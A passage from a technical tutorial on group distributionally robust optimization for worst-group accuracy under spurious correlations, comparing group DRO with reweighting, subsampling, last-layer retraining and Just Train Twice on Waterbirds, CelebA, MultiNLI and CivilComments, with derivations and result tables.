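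| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.337 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.120 | 0.55 |

The fourth group now has more than half the weight in the next gradient step. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise its weight to 0.82. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the first update would have raised it only from 0.25 to 0.252. The weights depend on all the losses so far, so a group that did badly early on keeps a high weight until the other groups' accumulated losses catch up.

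The extra bookkeeping adds little running time. Sagawa and colleagues report a running time within 5% of ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the same number of passes over the data.

They also prove a convergence bound. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the worst-group risk of the average of the first $T$ parameter vectors, minus the lowest achievable worst-group risk. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2mB\sqrt{10/T}, \qquad B^2 = (B_\Theta B_\nabla)^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m,$$

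where $B_\Theta$ bounds the size of the parameter vector, $B_\nabla$ the size of the gradient and $B_\ell$ the loss. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. The bound is loose: even with $B_\Theta B_\nabla = B_\ell = 1$ and four groups, it takes about 150,000 steps to guarantee an error of 0.1.

The proof requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which is true for logistic regression but not for neural networks. For neural networks, the evidence for the algorithm comes from experiments.

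The factor $m$ in front of the square root comes from choosing groups uniformly. An example from a group whose weight is close to zero is mostly wasted, because step 4 barely changes the model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, calculate that the bound guarantees an error of $\epsilon$ after on the order of $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ examples. They reduce this to $m \log m / \epsilon^2$, either by drawing one example from every group in each round or by using a bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to choose which option to try next. No method can do better than order $m/\epsilon^2$. These results also assume convexity.

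### When the network fits every training example

A large network can often fit its whole training set. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the model is nearly optimal for both the average and the worst-group training objectives. Group DRO has little training loss left to reduce, even if the model memorised the rare examples and will fail on new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs. The model must tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, entailed sentences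 containing such a word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

They started from pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them in up to three ways. The standard setting used default regularisation, meaning the usual limits on how closely a model fits its training data, and ran to convergence. Another setting greatly increased the $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, from $\lambda = 0.0001$ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The early-stopping setting cut training to a single pass over the data on the image tasks, instead of 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and to three passes instead of 20 on MultiNLI. The test accuracies were:

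| Dataset and setting | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
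| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the standard setting, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group of every dataset. On CelebA, both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%, and on MultiNLI they were less than a point apart. But on Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points better, even though both models fitted every training image.

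Regularisation alone doesn't help the worst group. On CelebA, early stopping lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 25.0% and raised group DRO's to 88.3%. A regularised model can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM classified only 40.4% of its worst group correctly on the training data, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. The same penalty narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

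The right kind of regularisation depends on the model. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10 for BERT on MultiNLI, but none improved on using no penalty, and only early stopping worked.

### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularised model usually does worse on new cases than on its training data, and the difference tends to be larger for small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group but only 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the small group with a higher test loss.

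Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The square root follows the general form of statistical bounds on overfitting, but the formula is a heuristic. With $C = 2$, which gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups' adjusted losses are therefore equal when the training loss for the waterbirds is 0.23 lower than for the landbirds.

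The adjustment doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged and affects training only through the group weights. Adding the same terms to the average loss would have no effect on training, because they would sum to a constant.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting $C$ too high overcompensates. At $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, performance improved on the small groups but worsened on landbirds on land.

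### Group DRO and reweighting

A simpler alternative is to choose the weights in advance. The usual choice weights each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, or equivalently draws from every group equally often, so that the model trains as if all groups were the same size. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ERM and group DRO after tuning the penalty and the stopping time for each method. The worst-group test accuracies, with standard errors in brackets, were:

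| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the image datasets, reweighting accounts for most of the improvement over ERM: 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Group DRO gains a further 3.4 points on Waterbirds, about twice the standard error of that difference, assuming the two results are independent. The standard error reflects only the size of the test group, not the variation between training runs. Sagawa and colleagues also gave group DRO some extra tuning by trying six values of $C$ at one penalty strength. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces later figures from Yang and colleagues, in which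 group DRO leads resampling by only about one point on Waterbirds and under two on CelebA.

The case for group DRO is stronger on MultiNLI, where reweighting did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rare groups and neglected the others. Inverse-frequency weights depend only on a group's size, which may not reflect how hard the group is. Group DRO instead bases its weights on each group's loss.

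The weights that minimize the worst-group loss can differ from equal ones. Suppose group 1 has loss $\theta^2$ and group 2 has loss $4(\theta - 1)^2$. With equal weights, the minimum is at $\theta = 0.8$, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. The lowest worst-group loss is about 0.44, at $\theta = 2/3$, where the two losses are equal. Minimizing the weighted average loss gives the same solution if group 1 has weight 2/3 and group 2 has weight 1/3.

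Sagawa and colleagues prove that the group DRO solution also minimises the ordinary expected loss under some worst-case distribution $Q^*$ when the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters and both the parameter set and the uncertainty set are convex and compact. This holds because, under these conditions, swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the value of the problem. Reweighting the groups to match $Q^*$ isn't a practical substitute for group DRO, though, because finding $Q^*$ generally requires solving the DRO problem first.

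Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist at all. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Three possible parameter values are enough to see why:

| Parameter value | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
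| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted loss of $\theta^*$ is 0.6 for any weights. If point 1 has at least half the weight, the weighted loss of $\theta_1$ is at most 0.5. Otherwise, the weighted loss of $\theta_2$ is below 0.5. No weighting therefore selects $\theta^*$. The example proves that group DRO can reach solutions that fixed weights cannot, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real networks.

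### Why different weights can lead to the same model

Zhai and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the ties between group DRO and ERM. They define *generalised reweighting* as any procedure that repeatedly gives each training example a weight and takes a step to reduce the weighted loss. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all fit this definition, as do DRO methods based on CVaR or a chi-square ball. Zhai and colleagues show that under certain conditions all these methods produce the same model.

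The argument is simplest for a linear model $f(x) = \langle\theta, x\rangle$ with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} x_i \big(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\big).$$

The change in $\theta$ is a linear combination of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for any weights $q_i^{(t)}$. If these inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the training labels exactly, so every weighting that brings the training loss to zero produces the same change in $\theta$.

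For example, suppose two training inputs, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, both have the label 3. Many parameter vectors fit both, including $(3,3,0)$. But gradient descent starting from zero can only reach vectors of the form $(a, b, a+b)$, of which only $(1,1,2)$ fits. Giving one example 100 times the weight of the other changes the path gradient descent takes, but it still ends at $(1,1,2)$.

Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

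The result also holds for very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, provided that the example weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small. The difference between the reweighted network's predictions and those of ERM then shrinks to zero as the width grows. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap and doesn't depend on the example weights.

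A small amount of regularisation makes little difference to this. For wide networks with squared loss, if the regularised model's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the six-image experiment, all three methods produced the same model with a penalty of 0.1, but a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and produced three different models. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that regularisation helped group DRO only when it was strong enough to lower training accuracy.

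The theorems assume a linear model or an extremely wide network, whose behaviour may not carry over to ordinary networks. They describe what happens after unlimited training, so they don't cover early stopping. The 17-point difference on Waterbirds also shows that two real networks can both fit the training set and still behave differently on new data.

If training has to continue until the model fits every training example, the theory suggests changing something other than the loss weights. More data or better pretraining can help, because the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point. Another option is to change the form of the loss so that smaller groups get wider margins.

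The logistic loss is part of the problem because it falls exponentially as the margin grows. Multiplying an example's loss by 100 is roughly like requiring $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ more units of margin, which becomes negligible once margins are large. Zhai and colleagues point to a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead. With such a loss, the weights affect the ratio between margins, and that effect persists as the margins grow.

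### How many examples extra groups require

Multi-distribution learning theory studies how much data it takes to do well on $k$ distributions at once. Treating each group as a distribution gives the group DRO problem. The amount of data needed depends on the target error $\varepsilon$ and on the VC dimension $d$ of the model class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

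Learning a single distribution to within $\varepsilon$ of the best model in the class takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples when no model is perfect. Repeating this for every group would take $dk/\varepsilon^2$. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked how far below that one can go, since the known upper and lower bounds didn't match. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, answered with an algorithm that needs on the order of

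$$\frac{d + k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently proved nearly the same result. For $d = 1000$, $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, one distribution requires 10 million examples, 100 distributions require 11 million, and learning each separately requires a billion.

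This result is limited for an ordinary training set because the learner must be able to choose which group to sample next, so that it can collect more data from the difficult groups. Someone with only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land can give them more weight but can't collect more. Zhang, Bai and colleagues study training with a fixed number of examples $n_g$ from each group. For convex losses, their method has an excess risk on group $g$ of order $1/\sqrt{n_g} + 1/n_{\min}$, up to a factor of $\log m$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. The smallest group therefore has little effect on the excess risk of larger groups, but its own excess risk still shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$.

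The other condition is that the learned predictor is allowed to be random. In the example with two data points, tossing a coin to choose between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, which is better than the 0.6 of $\theta^*$. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that if the learner must return a single, deterministic model from the class, some problems require on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the saving disappears. But a random predictor could give two identical patients different answers, and a hospital might reasonably object to that.

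Label noise can also make extra groups more expensive. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, assume that one classifier in the class is the best possible for every group and that the chance of a wrong label is always below some limit under one half. With a single distribution, this assumption reduces the cost to order $d/\varepsilon$. With $k$ distributions and a noise rate of 25%, they prove that any method needs at least the order of

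$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

For the same $d$, $k$ and $\varepsilon$, this comes to 100,000 examples for one distribution and 1.1 million for 100 distributions. The extra examples are needed to check whether a classifier is good enough on each group. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes thousands of cases, since even 10,000 cases leave a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Hanashiro and colleagues allow a different classifier for each group, so the lower bound also applies to the harder task of finding one classifier for all groups.

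They also consider requiring the error on each group to be within $\varepsilon$ of that group's own lowest achievable error, which is another form of Agarwal and Zhang's regret criterion. This requires at least on the order of $k\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ additional examples, or about 316,000 here, because those lowest errors aren't known in advance.

None of these formulas can predict how much data a particular neural network will need, because its VC dimension is usually far larger than the training set. They also describe the hardest problems of each kind. An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues gives more direct evidence about training with many groups. On CelebA, they replaced the gender attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared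 with 86.7% for the correct grouping and 37.8% for ERM. The imperfect grouping lowered accuracy by about eight points but kept most of the improvement over ERM.

### Signs of a failed run

You can diagnose most failures from the group weights and separate training and validation curves for each group. If training accuracy approaches 100% in every group while validation accuracy stays low in one, the model has memorised that group. The remedy is a stronger penalty or fewer passes over the data. Changing $\eta_q$ is unlikely to help, because all the weightings lead to similar models once the training loss is near zero.

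If one group gets almost all the weight and its loss still doesn't fall, its labels may be noisy or the task may be harder for that group. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, after flipping 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. That group's loss remained the highest, so group DRO ended up training on it alone.

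The first step should be to check a sample of the group's labels by hand. If the labels are correct but the error is unavoidable, regret is a more suitable objective than loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest minimising the average loss of the $k$ worst groups, which limits any one group's weight to $1/k$. For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, setting $k = 2$ gives an objective of 0.9 instead of 1.5, and the group with loss 0.3 counts as much as the one with loss 1.5.

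Piratla and colleagues propose giving more weight to groups whose gradients also reduce the loss of the other groups. In the noisy example, this lowered the worst-group test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. But their convergence proof is about the average loss across groups, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst group.

Group DRO can give a very small group too much weight even when its labels are correct. In another of Piratla and colleagues' simulations, the groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and group DRO gave half of the weight to the group of 2. Increasing $C$ would make this worse, since the adjustment is largest for the smallest group. Collecting more examples or merging the group with a similar one would be better. If the small groups do well on validation data while the large ones get worse, $C$ is probably too high.

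The validation results themselves may be unreliable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with scarce data and a spurious correlation that was as strong in the validation set as in training. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and tuning unreliable, and they note that researchers introducing new methods often validate them on sets with plenty of such examples.

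If the Waterbirds validation set had the same mix of groups as the training set, for example, it would have only about 14 waterbirds on land. At a true accuracy of 85% on that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be almost ten points, more than the improvement from the group adjustment.

If the best stopping time or value of $C$ changes from one random split to the next, the validation set needs more minority examples, even if they have to come from the training data. Sagawa and colleagues moved data this way for MultiNLI, reshuffling the standard split of about 90% training and 5% public validation into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% testing. If there are still too few minority examples to tune group DRO, methods with less to tune, such as discarding part of the larger groups or retraining only the last layer, become more attractive.

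## Cheaper alternatives and the need for group labels

Labelling the training data for group DRO means annotating 162,770 photographs on CelebA, and in a hospital it could mean asking a radiologist to check every film again for a chest tube. Several cheaper methods use fewer labels, or use them at a different stage. Experiments on the standard split of Waterbirds normally use these labels:

| Method | Training images with group labels | Validation images with group labels | Use of the validation labels |
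|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, reweighting, subsampling | 4,795 | 1,199 | Tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | 0 | 1,199 | Fitting the last layer and tuning |
| Group inference from a labelled sample | 0 | 1,199 | Predicting the training groups and tuning |
| CVaR training, Just Train Twice | 0 | 1,199 | Tuning |

Even the methods that train without group labels use 1,199 of them for tuning.

### Subsampling to equal group sizes

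Subsampling keeps every example of the smallest group and randomly discards examples from the others until all groups are the same size. Ordinary ERM then runs on the remaining examples. Waterbirds keeps 224 images (four groups of 56), less than 5% of its training set. CelebA keeps 5,548 images, and MultiNLI keeps 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this with more elaborate methods. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and stopping time with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Besides the three datasets above they used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of identities such as "Muslim" or "female" are spuriously correlated with toxicity. The average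 worst-group test accuracies were:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
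| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On three of the four datasets, the methods that use group labels in training don't differ significantly. A model trained on 224 bird pictures does as well as group DRO trained on all 4,795, and an epoch takes about 5 minutes instead of 39 (medians over the experiments).

Subsampling is also less sensitive to regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 points for group reweighting, but only 1.5 points for subsampling. This is consistent with the theory that example weights stop mattering once a model fits every example. Removing an example still has an effect, because the model no longer has to fit it.

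The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO leads subsampling by nine points. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut can't help a model with most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding 96% of the examples hurts the model more than removing such a mild shortcut helps it. They illustrate this with a single sentence pair, which they describe as cherry-picked, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

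Class reweighting samples each class equally often, so it needs only class labels. Even without group labels, it can help a rare group that belongs to a rare class. On CelebA, 15% of the people are blond, and balancing the classes raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the training examples sampled. Subsampling the classes works less well, with a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% on CivilComments, possibly because deleting examples at random leaves too few from rare groups.

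### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier is a linear model that turns the outputs of the earlier layers, called features, into scores for the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained with ERM often learn relevant features, such as the shape of the bird, but give too much weight to background features in the last layer. When they tested one such network on Waterbirds pictures with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained with no minority examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

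Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore replaces only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Pass the held-out images through it and record the features, which are 2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet50.
3. Draw a random subset with the same number of images from each group. On Waterbirds this is 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
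5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half, then refitted on the whole set. The penalty matters with 2,048 features and about 500 examples. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

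They also tried fitting the last layer on a balanced part of the training data. The worst-group accuracies, alongside published figures for group DRO, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last layer refitted on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| The same, with minority groups kept out of the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
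| Last layer refitted on held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Held-out data works better than reused training data for retraining the last layer because the network has already adapted its features to the rare examples it trained on. New examples from the same group have different features, so a last layer fitted to the old ones transfers badly. Someone who has group labels only for the training data can leave the minority groups out of the first stage and use them in the second. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, similarly trains the features on one part of the training set and the classifier on another.

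The method depends on the first stage having learned useful features. Without pretraining on ImageNet, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, whose 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. On the much larger CelebA, it still reached 85.0%.

### What group DRO changes inside the network

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to test whether group DRO's advantage over ERM comes from learning better features. If it does, group DRO should keep its lead after both networks' last layers are retrained in the same way.

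On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. Retraining the last layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all six datasets in the study, no group-robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points when both had retrained last layers. The best group DRO models gained nothing from retraining, except on a satellite-image dataset whose validation and test images came from later years than the training images. Group DRO's benefit therefore seems to come largely from weighting existing features better in the last layer.

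Izmailov and colleagues measured feature quality only by how well a linear classifier could recover the right answer from the features. Pretraining and architecture mattered more than the training objective. A ConvNext Large network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then trained with ERM, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. The same kind of network reached 94% without the Waterbirds training set, with only a new last layer fitted to validation images. Many of the bird species are classes in the pretraining data, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a method can learn features for an unfamiliar task.

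Retraining has been less effective on medical images. Izmailov and colleagues found that it often failed to improve models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, where most positive images show a chest drain. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also studied medical data and concluded that retraining can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

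### Using high loss in place of a label

If nobody has labelled the groups, one can treat the cases with high loss as a substitute for the worst group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used this idea for systems that developers retrain on data from their own users. People who get poor results from a speech recogniser may stop using it, so the next training set contains fewer people like them. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $b_k$ the number of new arrivals, and $\nu$ the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises:

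$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Suppose that two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round, and each loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. If the error rates stay at 10% and 40%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,500 users. The second group then makes up only 20% of the training data, despite equal arrivals, so its errors count for even less in the average loss that ERM minimizes.

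In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, both groups started with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. Small random differences made ERM favour one group, and on most runs accuracy for the other fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Training over a chi-square ball kept accuracy at about 80%.

The ball needs no group labels, but it needs a lower bound $\alpha_{\min}$ on the smallest group's share. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a radius of $(1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$ is large enough for the worst-case risk to be an upper bound on every group's risk. If the smallest share is 20%, that radius is 16, but the distance calculated earlier shows that $1/\alpha_{\min} - 1$, or 4, is enough.

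The bound is useful if losses differ mainly between groups. If a group has a low average loss but contains a few very hard cases, robust training may concentrate on those cases rather than on a group whose losses are high throughout.

Hashimoto and colleagues also trained text-prediction systems on 366,361 tweets, with varying shares of African-American English. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using the systems, rate the systems and say whether they would keep using them. The answers were then used to simulate how the user groups would change over time. In the simulation, robust training raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the high-loss cases may not match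 the groups that have suffered discrimination.

CVaR training concentrates on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest current loss. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found in *Just Train Twice* that it raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 47.2% to 64.4% on CelebA, but only from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and by 0.1 points on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds the best $\alpha$ was 0.2. Waterbirds on land, the rare group, made up between 1% and 10% of the selected fifth, and at some points in training the selection included as few as 20% of the group's examples. The selection changed with the model, so the group repeatedly gained and lost extra weight.

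Just Train Twice makes the selection once:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second model in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times per epoch and every other example appears once.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Just Train Twice reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments, higher than CVaR training on all four.

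Training of the first model has to stop early enough that it still relies on the shortcut and gets the rare group wrong. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the method can fail if this model overfits. In the extreme case, the model classifies every training example correctly, so the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, stopping between 40 and 60 epochs worked well, and accuracy was lower outside that range.

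In Liu and colleagues' figures, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. More than half of the set was waterbirds on water, even though their background matches their label. Liu and colleagues think the first model misclassified these because waterbirds are less common overall. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit on this dataset seems to come from balancing the classes. That would help explain why simple class reweighting does about as well in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

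### Mislabelled examples and outliers

A high loss can also mean the label is wrong. Suppose 1% of the Waterbirds training images, or 48, are mislabelled. A first model that hasn't memorised these labels will disagree with most of them, so the mislabelled images enter the error set in about the same numbers as the 49 waterbirds on land. Just Train Twice then gives extra weight to both, and the second model learns to repeat the labelling mistakes. CVaR training has the same problem. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged it in 2018 and left open whether one method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

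Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that DRO performed poorly and unstably on large datasets, partly because of outliers. Their remedy ignores the examples with the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the remainder. In terms of distributions, it treats the training data $P$ as a mixture of clean data $P'$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers $\tilde P$, and chooses the most favourable split:

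$$\min_\theta \; \inf_{P'} \Big\{ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}(P')} R_Q(\theta) \;:\; P = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P \ \text{ for some } \tilde P \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}(P')$ is the uncertainty set around the clean data, such as a chi-square ball or the set used for CVaR. In practice, the procedure filters out the worst-fitting examples at every gradient step (*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, 2024).

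This works as intended if outliers make up a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the data and have higher losses than the rare group. Suppose the 48 mislabeled images in the example have the highest losses, followed by the 56 waterbirds on land. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1% removes exactly the mislabeled images. Setting it to 2% removes 96 images, including 48 of the 56 rare birds. If the rare birds had higher losses than the mislabeled images, even 1% would remove mainly birds that the method should protect. The losses alone aren't enough to tell which case applies, so someone has to look at a sample of the discarded images.

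*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also objects that the filtering algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. It adds that the theory relies on unusual assumptions about how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is, which can lead to weaker error bounds than those from standard robust statistics.

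### Inferring the groups

Another approach is to predict the missing group labels and train as if the predictions were correct. Some methods infer groups from a first model's mistakes or by clustering its features. Others start with a small labelled sample. Spread Spurious Attribute, which Kirichenko and colleagues used for comparison, uses the validation set's attribute labels to predict those of the training data. Its worst-group accuracies were 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. With the same labels, last-layer retraining was about four points better on Waterbirds and about two points worse on MultiNLI.

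A model that predicts the attribute accurately on average can still identify a small group poorly. Suppose a model identifies the background correctly in 95% of Waterbirds images. It will correctly place about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land in that group, but will also place about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water there, so half of the inferred group is wrong. If the bird classifier's error is 40% on waterbirds on land and 2% on waterbirds on water, its error on the inferred group is about 21%, roughly half its error on the real group.

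A softer version weights each image by its predicted group probabilities, so that images with uncertain predictions count less. This helps only if the predictor has low confidence on the images it gets wrong. Inferring attributes that people have not disclosed, such as religion or ethnicity, also raises an ethical problem, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* notes the risk of misuse.

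### Group labels used only for tuning

A paper may describe a method as needing no group labels in training, yet use a labelled validation set to choose the penalty, the stopping time and the size of the upweighting. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by tuning for average validation accuracy instead. They included Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one and uses it to find difficult examples. Worst-group test accuracy fell sharply for all three methods:

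| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR training | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

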